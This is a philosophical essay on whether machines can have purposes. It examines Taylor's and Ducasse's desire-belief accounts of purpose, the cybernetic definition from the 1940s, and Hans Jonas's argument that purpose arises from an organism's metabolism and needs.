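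The Holy Grail does not exist, but someone could give a knight who is searching for it a convincing forgery. He would stop searching and go home. If he then learned that the cup was forged, he would set out again. The cup has not changed, and no new signal has come from the Grail. Only his belief has changed. A behaviourist can record all these movements, but will find it hard to explain them without saying what the knight believed the cup was.

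### Desire, belief and the behaviour itself

In the rejoinder Taylor called Rosenblueth and Wiener's discussion "penetrating and admirably lucid" and agreed that it removed some difficulties. He also accepted that they had fairly rebuked him for giving no account of purpose himself, but not that the omission weakened his case. He was right, because one can show that a definition covers a broken clock without having a better definition.

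Taylor then offered a desire-belief account, on which purposeful behaviour has three elements. The agent desires something that is still in the future, believes that a certain course of behaviour will bring it about, and behaves in that way. The desire and the belief both exist at the time of the behaviour, so the account doesn't require a future cause. It also covers the knights who rode out to find the Grail, since it requires only that they desired the Grail and believed that riding out would lead them to it. The broken clock desired nothing, so its stopping at midnight served no purpose of its own.

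Taylor also distinguished what a purpose is from how others find out about it. He allowed that people learn of one another's purposes by observing behaviour, but noted that an agent "need not wait and observe his own behavior" to discover his own purpose. A woman running for a bus does not infer from her running that she wants to catch it. Behaviour may thus be the best public evidence of a purpose without being the purpose itself, just as a fever is evidence of an infection.

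Psychologists had argued over this distinction in the 1920s. Edward Tolman at first held that an observer finds purpose in the behaviour itself. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of merely inferring it. Tolman conceded that the concept was inferred but insisted that it was still objective. His example suggests that Rosenblueth and Wiener could have accepted Taylor's distinction and continued to study purpose experimentally, though they would have had to drop the claim that purpose is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour.

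Taylor says that the belief may be tacit. He admits that talk of tacit or unconscious belief may seem incongruous, and he explains it with the example of a man whose chair collapses under him. One may say that the man believed the chair would hold him, although he had not thought about the chair or its condition. Taylor says that desire may be tacit in a similar way. He needs this broad sense because people do most things without reflection. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water is acting purposefully, even if he does not first tell himself that the tap works.

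Taylor acknowledges in a footnote to his rejoinder that Ducasse's 1926 paper had suggested the analysis. He could also have cited Perry as a precedent, though he had earlier named him as a forerunner of the cybernetic thesis. Perry provisionally defined purpose as an action's determination "by its agreement with the agent's expectation". An expectation is much closer to the belief in Taylor's analysis than to anything in the 1943 essay.

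### Ducasse's analysis of 1926

Ducasse reached his definition through a theory of explanation. He held that one explains a fact by proposing another fact that would have been sufficient to produce it under some known law of connection. Shaking the tree explains why the apple fell, because ripe apples fall when someone shakes an apple tree. The law cannot be merely statistical. For example, one may correctly guess from an animal's cloven hoofs that it chews the cud, but chewing the cud does not explain the hoofs.

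Taylor thinks purposive explanation goes wrong when people confuse what is sufficient for a thing with what is necessary for it. A plant needs moisture to live, so one may infer from a living plant that it has had moisture, but its staying alive does not explain how the moisture got there. Ducasse describes a hospital ward where all the soldiers had wounds in non-vital organs, which a pious man took as a sign of God's mercy. Ducasse points out that this would follow only if none of the soldiers who were shot had died.

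Ducasse applied the same reasoning to the body. J. S. Haldane had pointed to physiological equilibria, such as the proportion of salts in the blood, in which a disturbance causes its own correction. The animal sickens or dies if the proportion is not maintained. Ducasse replied that one may infer from an animal's good health that something maintained the proportion, but not that anything did so in order to keep the animal healthy. Physiologists who do not yet know the mechanism should conclude that they lack the explanation, and they have no reason to add a purpose.

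The situation is different when there is an agent. Suppose Y happens only if X happens first. An agent who believes this and wants Y is likely to do X. This is a law of the right form, since the belief and the desire are together sufficient, or nearly so, to produce the act. The dependence of Y on X is now part of the explanation, but, as Ducasse says, only as something the agent believes. The belief need not be true. Ducasse did not discuss searches for things that do not exist, but his account covers them because of this step.

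Ducasse defines an act as purposive if the agent believes in such a law, desires the result, and the belief and desire together cause the act. The third condition makes his definition stricter than one that requires only desire, belief and fitting behaviour. Suppose a man wants to wake his neighbour and believes that a loud crash would do it. On his way downstairs he trips over a bucket, which makes a loud crash. His behaviour fitted his desire and belief, but he did not kick the bucket over on purpose. Ducasse's definition excludes this case because the man's desire and belief did not make him trip.

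Even causation by a desire and a belief is not quite enough to make an act purposeful. If the thought of waking the neighbour made the man so nervous that he stumbled, his desire and belief caused the crash, but it was still an accident. They have to cause the act by guiding it, and it is hard to say what guidance is. Feedback is one natural answer, since a man who means to knock over the bucket adjusts his foot if the bucket is further away than he thought. The cybernetic account may therefore contain something that the desire-belief account lacks.

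### Whether the account explains purpose

Taylor and Ducasse may seem only to restate what they set out to explain, since "He digs because he wants gold and believes that digging will produce it" sounds much like "He digs in order to find gold". Ducasse was alert to explanations of this sort. He begins his paper by denying that we explain why a man sleeps after taking opium when we say that men who take opium always do.

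The desire-belief account predicts more than a bare statement of purpose does, because desires and beliefs can vary separately. If Ducasse's gold prospector reads that the gold is in the creek and not on the hill, he still wants gold but moves his camp. If he inherits a fortune, he may keep all his beliefs about the hill and stop digging. Neither change could be predicted just from knowing that his purpose is to find gold. Ducasse also requires independent evidence that the agent and the agent's beliefs and desires exist. He suggests that teleological explanations fell into disrepute because people so often invented an agent to fit the explanation.

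Taylor locates the directedness of a knight's quest for a nonexistent Grail in the knight's state of mind rather than in his behaviour. But it is just as puzzling that a desire can be directed to something that does not exist, and Taylor does not explain how a state of mind comes to be about anything.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett says that we need a theory of what behaviour must be like before we can reasonably interpret it as showing beliefs and desires, which is part of what is missing here. He expects this theory to fit inside a broader theory of goals, which he bases on the work of Charles Taylor (1964). Richard Taylor uses desire and belief to say which behaviour has a goal. Bennett reverses this order and uses goal-directed behaviour to say what has desires and beliefs. If he is right, something like the cybernetic class of behaviour might be part of the foundation of the desire-belief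 account, even if it is a poor definition of purpose.

### Animals and machines under the account

Ducasse uses the example of a squirrel storing nuts to distinguish purposive from non-purposive behavior among animals. He assumes nobody would say the squirrel believes the nuts will save it from starving next winter, or that it now desires not to starve then. If so, the squirrel is regulating its food supply but is not acting with that purpose. The prospector is acting with a purpose, because everyone agrees that he wants gold and thinks he will probably find it.

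The squirrel may still have a more immediate purpose. It may want to get this nut into this hole and expect its scratching to make the hole deeper. Ducasse's definition allows this, because it excludes only ends beyond what the animal can want or expect. For a very simple animal, that may exclude every end.

Taylor's appeal to tacit beliefs makes the contrast that Ducasse wanted harder to maintain. Taylor says that the man believed his chair would hold him, even though he never thought about it. It would be arbitrary to deny that a cat leaping on to a rotten branch tacitly believed the branch would hold it, even though the cat never thought about it either. One might then say that the squirrel tacitly believes that next winter will come. If Taylor allows this, he loses Ducasse's contrast, and it is unclear what stops him from attributing a tacit belief to an amoeba. If he does not allow it,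 he needs a reason that does not also rule out the man's belief about his chair.

One possible reason is that the man's behaviour would change with the facts he learns. If he learned that a leg of the chair was cracked, he would stand. If a keeper fed a squirrel generously through five winters and it still stored as many nuts every autumn, it would give no sign that its storing depends on any belief about hunger. This test makes belief a matter of degree, since animals differ in how much they can learn and how far learning affects what they do. Bennett expects this, saying that the concepts of belief and desire should apply strongly to human beings and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and "tail off" towards animals of which only weaker analogues are true. Taylor's definition allows only a yes or a no and gives no guidance on such cases.

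Whether a machine could meet the account depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. Ducasse says it makes no essential difference to his definition whether one describes these states in terms of consciousness or purely in terms of neurons and nerve currents. If they turn out to be neural mechanisms of a particular kind, the purposive acts are those that involve such mechanisms. He concludes that mechanism and teleology are logically compatible. He denies purpose to inanimate nature because it has no beliefs or desires, so his argument leaves open whether someone could build a thing that had them.

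Taylor and Ducasse require a belief that the behaviour will bring about a particular result. A cybernetician might call the thermostat's set point its desire and its temperature reading its belief. The reading can even be false, as when somebody puts a candle beside the thermometer and the house goes cold, but it is not a belief about what the thermostat's behaviour will bring about. If an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake, the house grows colder and the thermostat keeps the cooling unit running. A person trying to warm a room would soon stop turning a knob after finding that it made the room colder, but the thermostat has no equivalent of that discovery.

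*Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a dissertation from Indiana University, sets out a thesis, held by Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper, that an agent acts with a certain purpose if and only if it persists until it reaches the result and is "docile" with respect to it. An agent persists, in this sense, if it varies its responses after the first fails until one succeeds. Tolman used "docility" to mean a readiness to learn which responses work. The wrongly connected thermostat neither varies its response nor learns, but an engineer could build a machine that did both, and by this thesis it would act with a purpose.

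Someone who thinks a desire must be felt will not accept that such a machine desires anything. Taylor's account does not settle the matter, because he allows desires as tacit as the belief about the chair, and nobody feels those. His objections count against attributing purposes to the torpedoes and thermostats of the 1940s, and against the cybernetic definition that included them, but they do not prove that no machine could have a purpose.

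### Moulyn's note and Taylor's later view

The next year, A. C. Moulyn (1951) responded to the exchange with a short note in the same journal, reusing Rosenblueth and Wiener's title, "Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior". Moulyn suggested that the recent discussions had overlooked "the psychological side of the problem". The pages the note refers to include Taylor's rejoinder, in which Taylor used desires and beliefs to define purpose but said very little about the states themselves, so a reader with psychological interests could fairly feel that the subject had hardly come up.

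Taylor later gave up the view he had taken from Ducasse. Ducasse held that an act is purposive because a belief and a desire jointly cause it, so he could count purposive explanation as a kind of causal explanation. In *Action and Purpose* (1966), Taylor argued that explaining an action by its purpose does not explain it causally. He also argued that a person can cause an action, and that this is different from a desire or some other event inside the person causing it. A machine whose inner states matched human beliefs and desires in every causal respect might satisfy Ducasse's definition, but on Taylor's 1966 view it would also have to be an agent to act for a purpose.

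## Jonas on having a purpose and serving one

Taylor's objections left open whether someone could build a machine with desires and beliefs. Jonas instead asked whose purpose it is that the torpedo should sink the ship. An axe is for felling trees, but only the woodcutter wants the tree down, so in Jonas's terms the axe serves a purpose that the woodcutter has. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the published version of his talk at the New School, he argues that a self-steering machine, like the axe, serves a purpose but does not have one.

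Aristotle and Kant already drew this distinction, as Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents*. Both held that organisms have purposes of their own, while a knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed one kind of machine with organisms when they called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". Jonas set out to show that such a machine, like the knife, gets its purpose from its makers or users.

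### A single theory of matter and mind

Jonas had studied under Martin Heidegger in the 1920s, and his dissertation dealt partly with the dualism of spirit and matter. Nahas thinks Jonas probably first came across cybernetics in Canada, through the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. Jonas was willing to let specialists judge the standing of cybernetics as a special science, but as a philosopher he was concerned with the further claim that one mechanistic model applies to material and mental phenomena "not equivalently but identically".

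Descartes had explained bodies as machines and treated the mind as something separate. In Jonas's view, this dualism survived by default because later materialists never replaced it with a theory that covered both body and mind. Jonas thought it would be of the utmost importance if the same concepts described both a torpedo and a train of thought, because philosophers would then have a unified picture of reality for the first time since Aristotle's followers lost theirs.

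The cyberneticians did have such ambitions. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2023) treats Jonas's critique as an episode in the long argument over whether science can account for purpose. Sachs notes that the Macy conferences were at first conferences on "Circular Causality and Teleological Mechanisms". In 1948, introducing a collection of papers on such mechanisms, Lawrence Frank said that they offered better ways to study not only self-regulating processes but also "self-directing personalities".

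Jonas also distrusted the cybernetic vocabulary, which he called "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical". He said that this makes it easy to pass back and forth between an artifact and its maker. An engineer says that a thermostat "senses" the cold, borrowing a word from human life. A physiologist then says that a shivering man senses the cold just as a thermostat does. The man and the thermostat now seem alike because the same word is used for both, although nobody has discovered anything new about the man.

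The accusation of intent is unfair to Rosenblueth and colleagues, who defined their main terms and admitted where the definitions were weak. But one member of the Macy group had a similar worry. Nahas records that at the seventh conference the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had begun in an "as if" spirit and then switched rather sharply to an "is" idiom while saying much the same things. A complaint about wording cannot settle whether a torpedo has a purpose, however, and Jonas went on to examine the definition itself.

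### Death as the goal of life

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines a goal as a "final condition", and Jonas takes the phrase literally. If the goal of an action is simply the condition in which it ends, he argues, then death is the goal of life and maximum entropy is the goal of everything.

Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out. When heat flows into or out of something at a steady temperature, its entropy changes by the amount of heat divided by the temperature in kelvin. If 1,000 joules of heat pass from a large pot of coffee at 80 °C (353 kelvin) into a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin), the coffee loses 1,000/353, or about 2.8 joules per kelvin, and the room gains 1,000/293, or about 3.4. The total rises by about 0.6, and it keeps rising until the coffee is as cool as the room, when the loss and the gain cancel. The total entropy of an isolated system never falls,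 so the system naturally ends in a state where all such differences have evened out, though nobody supposes that the coffee was trying to reach that state.

Jonas argues against the essay using its own examples of machines without a purpose, the clock and the roulette wheel. A clock left alone runs down, and a roulette wheel comes to rest. An old clock driven by a falling weight fits the essay's definition of purposeful behavior almost exactly. It supplies its own energy from a store that someone filled earlier, and it stops when the weight reaches the floor of the case, which is a definite correlation in space with another object.

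Rosenblueth and colleagues said there is no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock "strives". The movement regularly ends with the clock's weight on the floor, so their claim is true only because "strives" means more than "regularly ends in". They don't specify in their definition what else it means.

Taylor's example of a clock that broke down at midnight by accident does not count against the cybernetic account if a goal must be something that a kind of behaviour regularly reaches. Jonas's version of the objection, in which the clock runs down, is harder to answer because clocks run down every time.

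The cyberneticians can again fall back on feedback, but this helps less than one might expect if "feedback" means only that the gap shrinks according to the right equation. Suppose that a cup of coffee loses half of its remaining difference from the room every twenty minutes. It goes from 80 °C to 50, then 35, then 27.5. With e as the room's temperature minus the coffee's, this is

T(next) = T + 0.5 × e,

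which is exactly the rule for the heated room with k = 0.5. If someone warms the coffee again, it returns to 20 °C again, so it even recovers from disturbances.

A house with a well-adjusted thermostat may follow the same temperature curve as a cooling cup of coffee, although a badly adjusted thermostat can make the house overshoot its set point, whereas the coffee can never become colder than the room by cooling alone. The equation alone therefore does not distinguish a thing that controls its temperature from one that merely cools. This supports, on a narrow point, what Jonas wrote two years before his critique of cybernetics, in a passage that Nahas quotes: mathematics "cannot decide" the problem of mechanism and teleology.

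Jonas's argument about endings therefore succeeds against the definition as written. A rabbit spends much of its life running from the condition that the definition, read literally, would make its goal. The argument does not yet count against torpedoes and thermostats, since something other than the equation may set them apart from coffee, and Jonas thinks something does.

### How a torpedo differs from a planet

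A planet's path depends on where the sun is, and a torpedo's path depends on where the ship is, but Jonas concedes that the dependence is of a different kind. The sun's gravity pulls the planet round. In the torpedo, a receptor picks up sound from the ship and its signal turns the rudder, while an engine running on the torpedo's own fuel drives it. Because the receptor and the engine are separate, the ship can steer the torpedo without supplying the force that moves it.

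An engineer can show the difference between the torpedo and the planet by rewiring the torpedo. If it steers by comparing the sound at a left and a right microphone, swapping the two wires will make it turn away from the ship, even though the sound and the engine are the same. No such swap is possible between the sun and the planet, because the pull that "informs" the planet of the sun's position also moves it.

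This also distinguishes the thermostat from the coffee. The heat that leaves the coffee both indicates the difference in temperature and removes it. In a thermostat, the thermometer takes up only a trace of heat from the room, and a furnace that burns its own fuel does the warming. One could connect the same thermometer to a cooler, a bell or nothing.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour partly draws this boundary. But the coffee's cooling counts as active under it, because the coffee supplies the heat it gives off. Jonas's separation of receptor and engine is a better boundary. It also excludes their light-blind machine, which has an engine but no receptor for the lamp.

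Jonas accepts that servo-mechanisms such as torpedoes have an organisation that stones and planets lack, and that animals have something like it too. In a 1948 passage that Sachs quotes, Wiener had described some of the nervous system's most characteristic activities as circular, running out through the muscles and back in through the sense organs. But Jonas disputes that a receptor, an engine and a connection between them are enough for a purpose. He thinks that in an animal, need joins perception to movement.

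### The manned torpedo and the axe

Jonas next asks what exactly would have the purpose of reaching the ship. None of the torpedo's parts has it. The microphone turns sound into a current, and would do the same on a workbench beside a radio. The rudder motor turns when current reaches it, and the propeller pushes against the water. If the torpedo has this purpose, it must have it as a whole.

To test whether the torpedo can have a purpose of its own, Jonas imagines a pilot inside it who listens for the ship and works the rudder by hand. There is then certainly a purpose on board, but it is the pilot's, and the torpedo is his instrument, as an axe is a woodcutter's. The woodcutter and the axe fell the tree together, but nobody thinks the pair has a purpose beyond the woodcutter's.

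Then a regulator replaces the pilot between the receptor and the rudder. As Sachs reconstructs the argument, the regulator is one more mechanical part and, like the others, cannot resist the increase of entropy. Jonas sees no sense in supposing that the pilot's purpose passes to the torpedo as a whole when he leaves.

The obvious reply to Jonas is that a person can want a glass of water even though no single neuron in his brain does. A neuron fires when the signals that reach it are strong enough, and a suitable current will make it fire in a dish. If a thing made only of parts without purposes could not have a purpose, then neither could a person. Jonas's inspection of the parts is harmless as long as it only moves the question from the parts to the whole. But he cannot then dismiss the whole because the regulator is merely another mechanical part, since a surgeon could say much the same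 of any piece of the brain.

Jonas's best answer is that an animal and a torpedo are wholes in different senses. In another essay he describes living things as systems of matter that are unities "for the sake of themselves, and continually sustained by themselves". A torpedo is one thing because engineers bolted its parts together and sailors handle it as one thing. If a bolt rusts through, the rest of the torpedo doesn't repair it. An animal replaces its own material and holds itself together by its own activity, so a purpose can belong to the animal itself. On this answer, the whole animal wants the water, and it is a mistake to ask which of its neurons wants it.

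This answers the objection about neurons, but it adds a premise that the search through the torpedo's parts did not supply. How Jonas knows that premise is true is also less clear than it looks. He imagines an observer who knows all of physics but has no body. Such an observer, he says, would see only physical processes meeting for a time in one place, and the organism as an individual would seem a fiction. Jonas holds that "life can only be known by life", and that people know better than this observer because they are living bodies themselves and have "inside knowledge".

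If a complete physical description leaves out even a rabbit's purpose, then finding no purpose in a physical description of the torpedo doesn't prove that it has none. Jonas has to start from what people know of their own purposes and extend it to rabbits because rabbits, like people, are alive. That gives him a reason to attribute purposes to rabbits and no similar reason to attribute them to torpedoes, but it doesn't show that torpedoes lack them.

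Sachs thinks Jonas conceded too much to his imaginary physicist. He agrees that the feedback loops of the 1940s could not account for purpose in living things, but argues that a different circular arrangement can. He draws on work in theoretical biology that describes an organism as a set of structures that maintain the whole by helping to maintain one another. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the lungs, which supply the oxygen the heart needs to keep beating. By contrast, a torpedo's rudder does nothing to maintain its microphones. If Sachs is right, an observer could state the difference between an organism and a torpedo in causal terms, without any inside knowledge, and Jonas's answer about neurons would have better support than Jonas gave it. That answer would also become a claim about how a thing is organised, which is something engineers try to copy.

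The example of the manned torpedo has a further weakness. It shows where the purpose lies while the pilot is on board, but Jonas needs a conclusion about the torpedo without him. A horse-drawn cart does not move itself, because the horse pulls it. If a builder replaces the horse with an engine, the vehicle does move itself, because it now has its own source of motion. A cybernetician can likewise say that replacing the pilot with a regulator gives the torpedo a purpose of its own. The comparison with an axe does not help Jonas here, because an axe does nothing without a woodcutter, while the torpedo still follows the ship without a pilot.

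Jonas can reply that the engine takes over the horse's pull, which is what made the horse the source of motion. The regulator takes over the pilot's listening and steering, but not his wanting anything. The pilot may decide that the war is lost and turn for home, and he does not want to be inside the torpedo when it explodes. The regulator has no counterpart to either. The reply is a good one, but it assumes that having a purpose involves more than steering towards something, which the cyberneticians deny.

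Rosenblueth and Wiener had used almost the same substitution in 1950, in their example of a pursuing car, to reach the opposite conclusion. Because the pursuit was similar with and without a driver, they saw no reason to describe the empty car differently. Jonas held that the purpose belonged to the driver, so he saw nobody in the empty vehicle who could have it. Each example persuades people who already accept its side's view of what a purpose is, so the manned torpedo does not prove that the unmanned one has no purpose.

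### The pilot and his commander

Jonas has a better argument, which explains why a regulator can so easily replace the pilot. The purpose that counts in the attack is the commander's. He wants the ship sunk, and he needs something in the torpedo to detect the ship and steer, which either a man or a regulator can do. The pilot has purposes of his own, but the commander was never using them, so he loses nothing when a regulator takes the pilot's place. On this account, the ease of the replacement does not show that the regulator has whatever the pilot had.

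A warehouse owner who replaces a night watchman with an alarm is in the same position. The watchman wanted his wages and hoped not to meet a burglar. The alarm does his job, perhaps better than he did, but it would be absurd to conclude that it wants wages or hopes for a quiet night. The owner could replace him because the job required only that something detect a broken window and make a noise.

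This argument still holds against the cybernetic case, because it refutes an inference on which that case partly depends. A machine that can take a man's place in a task shares with him whatever the task requires. But the task may not require his purposes, so the substitution doesn't show whether the machine shares them. The point holds even if one rejects everything else in Jonas's essay.

But something can serve a purpose and also have purposes of its own. The pilot serves the commander's purpose and has his own, and a sheepdog serves the shepherd but still has wants. Jonas therefore cannot infer that the torpedo has no purpose from the fact that the navy built it and uses it. His argument requires a separate reason, and the one he gives is that the torpedo has no needs.

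There is another limit further up the chain of command. The commander is carrying out an admiral's plan, and the admiral is carrying out a government's policy. A planning machine might replace the commander as the regulator replaced the pilot, and the admiral might not care. So being replaceable cannot be what distinguishes those who lack a purpose from those who have one. Jonas can accept this. On his view, the commander has a purpose because he is a living man who wants something, whatever his rank.

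The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr similarly said in 1974 that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the target. Mayr explained goal-directed processes in organisms by a program, such as the one he believed the genes contain. Nahas objects that this leaves Mayr having to find "mental" programs in the officer that would make the purpose his and not the torpedo's. Jonas avoids this problem because he never says that a purpose is a program, but he then has to say what else it is.

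Nahas himself defends a principle that he finds in Jonas and in several French philosophers of the same period. Goals must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe them, and the purposes of artifacts derive from those of agents. A torpedo is for something only because people already had purposes, so what it is for cannot explain how an animal has purposes. This is a sound objection to using artifacts as the model for all purpose. But the cyberneticians were making a claim about how the torpedo steers, which one can describe without mentioning what the navy wanted it for. The principle also does not determine which things are agents.

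### Whose goal the tremor misses

The cyberneticians' best evidence that people and machines have something in common was the patient with purpose tremor, who spills his water. Jonas thinks the comparison counts against them, because the patient fails to reach his own goal, while the machine that swings past the light fails to reach ours.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) introduces the machine as one "designed with the purpose of impinging upon a moving luminous goal", and this wording supports Jonas because it makes the purpose the designer's. A machine that corrects too strongly and veers away from the light follows its equation just as exactly as one that reaches it. Its path is a failure only if someone wants it to reach the light. The patient who spills his water can tell for himself that something has gone wrong, because he is still thirsty and his sleeve is wet. Next time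 he may hold the glass in both hands or ask for a straw.

This is one of Jonas's most telling examples, but "ours" is not quite right for every machine. Suppose a thermostat's dial has slipped, so that it holds the house at 25 °C while the householder wants 20. The thermostat fails by the householder's standard but succeeds by its own setting. A machine can therefore meet or miss a reference state of its own, whatever its owner wants. Jonas would answer that the setting is only another fact about the machine, and that nothing is worse for the thermostat when the room is warmer or cooler than the setting. This answer is reasonable, but it shifts the contrast from whose goal it is to whether anything matters to the machine.

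The medical test complicates the contrast further because the patient's goal comes from the examiner, much as the pilot's comes from the commander. As Rosenblueth and colleagues describe it, the patient is sitting at rest until someone asks him to carry the glass to his mouth. He may not be thirsty, but the goal becomes his own when he agrees and tries. A person can therefore have a goal that someone else supplied, so Jonas can't deny that the light is the machine's own goal merely because a designer put it there. He has to say what the patient adds when he takes up the examiner's request.

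None of this counts against the hypothesis about the cerebellum. A patient and a machine may have the same fault in a feedback loop even if only the patient is bothered by it. Jonas could accept everything physiologists might discover about the tremor and still say that they had explained only how a man fails to carry out his purpose, not what it is for him to have one.

### The cybernetician's own thinking

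Jonas's last charge in this part of the essay is that the cybernetician exempts himself from his own theory. He describes the behaviour of people and torpedoes alike as the working of feedback, yet he offers this description as true and wants readers to accept it for the reasons he has. He treats himself as someone who pursues the truth while treating everyone else as a mechanism that responds to signals. If he applied the theory to himself, his theorising would also be mechanical behaviour, and Jonas thinks it would lose its claim to be believed.

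The first half of the charge is only partly fair to the 1943 essay. Rosenblueth and colleagues write about what happens when "we" decide to pick up a glass, so they include themselves among the creatures whose purposes they discuss. Wiener did not exempt human beings from mechanism either. In a passage that Sachs quotes, he held that, for anyone concerned with morality or religion, the new mechanism was "fully as mechanistic as the old".

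Still, Jonas is right that there is a gap in the account. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took the concept of purpose from their own experience, then left that experience out of their definition. In their example of the glass of water, "we merely trip the purpose and the reaction follows automatically". Feedback explains the automatic reaction, but they say nothing about how a person comes to select one purpose rather than another, and they never apply their method of comparing inputs with outputs to that selection. They also justify their classification by saying that each division picks out a feature "deemed interesting", without asking what it is for a scientist to find something interesting.

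The second half of the charge, that a mechanical theory of thinking would undermine itself, is mistaken as it stands, because a belief with a mechanical cause can still be true. A pocket calculator that shows 56 after someone enters 7 × 8 reaches the right answer by a purely mechanical process. It is not right by luck, because its circuits are arranged so that what it shows depends on the numbers entered, just as a working thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. A thermometer stuck at 18 °C also has a mechanical cause for its reading and is sometimes correct, but no one should rely on it. A belief is worth trusting when its causes connect it with the facts. A cybernetician could say that science is a clear case of error correction, since a scientist whose prediction fails revises the theory and tries again.

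Jonas's best reply distinguishes a correct reading from a claim to be correct. When a thermometer reads 18 °C, it is the person looking at it, not the thermometer, who takes the reading to be right and might feel foolish on learning that it was stuck. The scientist does more than produce outputs that match the facts. He is trying to find out what is true, so if he is wrong he fails at his own aim, as the patient does when the water spills. A theory of purpose that covers the scientist has to account for this aim. The calculator and the thermometer are not models of it, because they only serve other people's wish to know.

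The cybernetician can answer that his aim as a scientist is itself a more complicated feedback process, whose reference state is agreement between theory and observation. This applies his theory to himself, so he is consistent. But Jonas can ask about this process, as he did about the torpedo, what makes the reference state the scientist's own goal and not just a condition that an observer notices him approaching. The charge that the cybernetician exempts himself therefore fails as a refutation, but Jonas can still demand that the theory account for the one purpose the cybernetician cannot disown, his wish to get the theory right.

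## Jonas on need as the source of purpose

Jonas has to meet his own demand and say what makes a goal someone's own. He does so in the fifth and last part of the 1953 essay. In his view, the patient who spills his water has a goal of his own because he is alive and has needs, and only living things have needs or act on them.

### Metabolism, concern and emotion

A rabbit breaks down its food, builds some of it into new tissue, burns the rest and gets rid of the waste. This exchange, metabolism, also renews the organs that carry it out, and the rabbit dies if metabolism stops for long. Jonas argues that an organism exists only by continually renewing itself, and that because this renewal can fail and end its existence, the organism is "concerned in existing". In animals, he says, this concern appears as emotion, such as hunger or fear, which joins perception to movement and turns some of the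 things an animal perceives into goals.

Jonas directs the step about emotion at the cyberneticians, who had tried to explain purposive behaviour with a receptor, an effector and a connection between them. A hungry fox that sees a rabbit across a field gives chase. After a large meal, the same fox may see the same rabbit at the same distance and lie down. The same light reaches its eyes both times, so the light alone does not make the rabbit a goal; on Jonas's account, the fox's hunger makes it one.

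Ezequiel Di Paolo's review *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas* explains why emotion should matter to animals in particular. An animal that moves about has to perceive and act to cross the distance to its food. It also has to get through the time before it eats, and emotion keeps it pursuing the food until then. It can go that long without food only because its metabolism has already stored energy.

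A feedback machine exists whether it is running or idle. A torpedo can lie in a storeroom for years and still be a torpedo. It destroys itself when it succeeds, since it explodes when it reaches the ship.

Dormant life complicates Jonas's claim that an organism, unlike a machine, exists only while it runs. Tardigrades, which are tiny water animals, can dry out, show no measurable metabolism for years and revive in a drop of water. A frozen embryo also exists while nothing in it runs. Jonas could reply that the embryo built itself before it was frozen and will have to go on building itself once it thaws, whereas the torpedo never did either. But that reply distinguishes organisms from machines by whether they make themselves, which is the main theme of his later book, and no longer by whether they exist only while running.

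### Free of its matter and dependent on it

Jonas reprinted the essay in revised form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), a collection that develops his philosophy of the organism. The central idea of that philosophy is older than the dispute with cybernetics. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, he describes the essence of life as an organising form "which has itself for a goal" and which stays independent of its matter by constantly changing that matter.

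A stone remains the same stone because it consists of the same material, but an animal remains the same animal even as its material is replaced. If an animal replaced a random 2 per cent of its material every day, less than 0.1 per cent of the original would remain after a year. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, explain that Jonas therefore places an organism's identity in its form, which the organism maintains by its own activity. He calls the organism's wholeness an "active performance".

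An organism is thus free with respect to its matter, in the limited sense that it does not depend on any particular atoms. But it always needs some matter, whereas a stone needs nothing and has no such freedom. Jonas considers this freedom and need inseparable, and he finds both in a single cell. An animal has more of both, since a hare can run to better grass but also starves sooner than the moss on a wall. Di Paolo notes that Jonas doubted whether the step from plant to animal was a gain in itself, because the greater freedom made life more precarious.

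Jonas contrasts organisms with engines. A rabbit's food turns into the rabbit, whereas fuel passes through an engine and leaves as waste without ever turning into pistons. He weakened the contrast in an appendix to one of the book's essays, where he exempted DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals from metabolism. These would then be fixed parts, rather like pistons, through which the rest of the matter flows. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, argue that neither DNA nor nerve cells are strictly unchanging, so Jonas made an exception that went against his own theory and that biology did not require.

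In the book, Jonas also avoids the objection he had raised against the cyberneticians, that if a goal were simply a final condition, death would be the goal of life. As Hverven and Netland explain, he holds that an organism's goal is the continuing process of living, which it never achieves once and for all. This is a sensible way to understand an organism's goal, and the cyberneticians could have made the same correction.

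### From having to keep going to being concerned

The weak point in Jonas's 1953 argument is the step from "an organism must keep going in order to exist" to "an organism is concerned to exist". Needing constant renewal to exist is different from having a stake in existing. A whirlpool over a plughole must also keep turning in order to exist, but nobody thinks it is concerned to exist.

Jonas bases need on the necessity of continual self-renewal and an elementary urge to continue. Biologists can establish the necessity, but Jonas has to prove the urge. The word "need" covers both, which makes the step from one to the other easy to miss. The same difficulty arises in a 1968 sentence, quoted by Nahas, where Jonas says that teleology enters where a thing's continued identity is "continually executed by something done". A whirlpool lasts only because something keeps happening, but to say that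 something is *done* already suggests that somebody does it.

Jonas took his notion of concern from Heidegger, who used the word *Sorge* (care) for the way human beings are involved in their own existence. Jonas extended it to every organism. Hverven and Netland point out that concern in this tradition need not be conscious, since it usually means a practical involvement that comes before reflection. This makes it less strange to call a bacterium concerned. But if concern is something felt, the facts of metabolism do not show that a bacterium has it, and if it is only the activity of keeping oneself going, it adds nothing to Jonas's premise, and other things that keep themselves going may have it too.

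The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras applied the dilemma to feeling. He read Jonas as starting with an outward process, metabolism, and then inserting an inner life into it. "Nothing in the domain of exteriority justifies such an interpolation," he objected in 2010. Hverven and Netland answer that Jonas never tried to derive concern from outward facts, and had himself written that "no mere analysis of the physical record" would reveal an organism's inner identity. In a later essay, translated into Czech as *Evoluce a svoboda*, Jonas complains that a biology restricted to outward facts can explain life completely as matter and still leave it more puzzling than before. He relies instead on what people know about life from being alive themselves.

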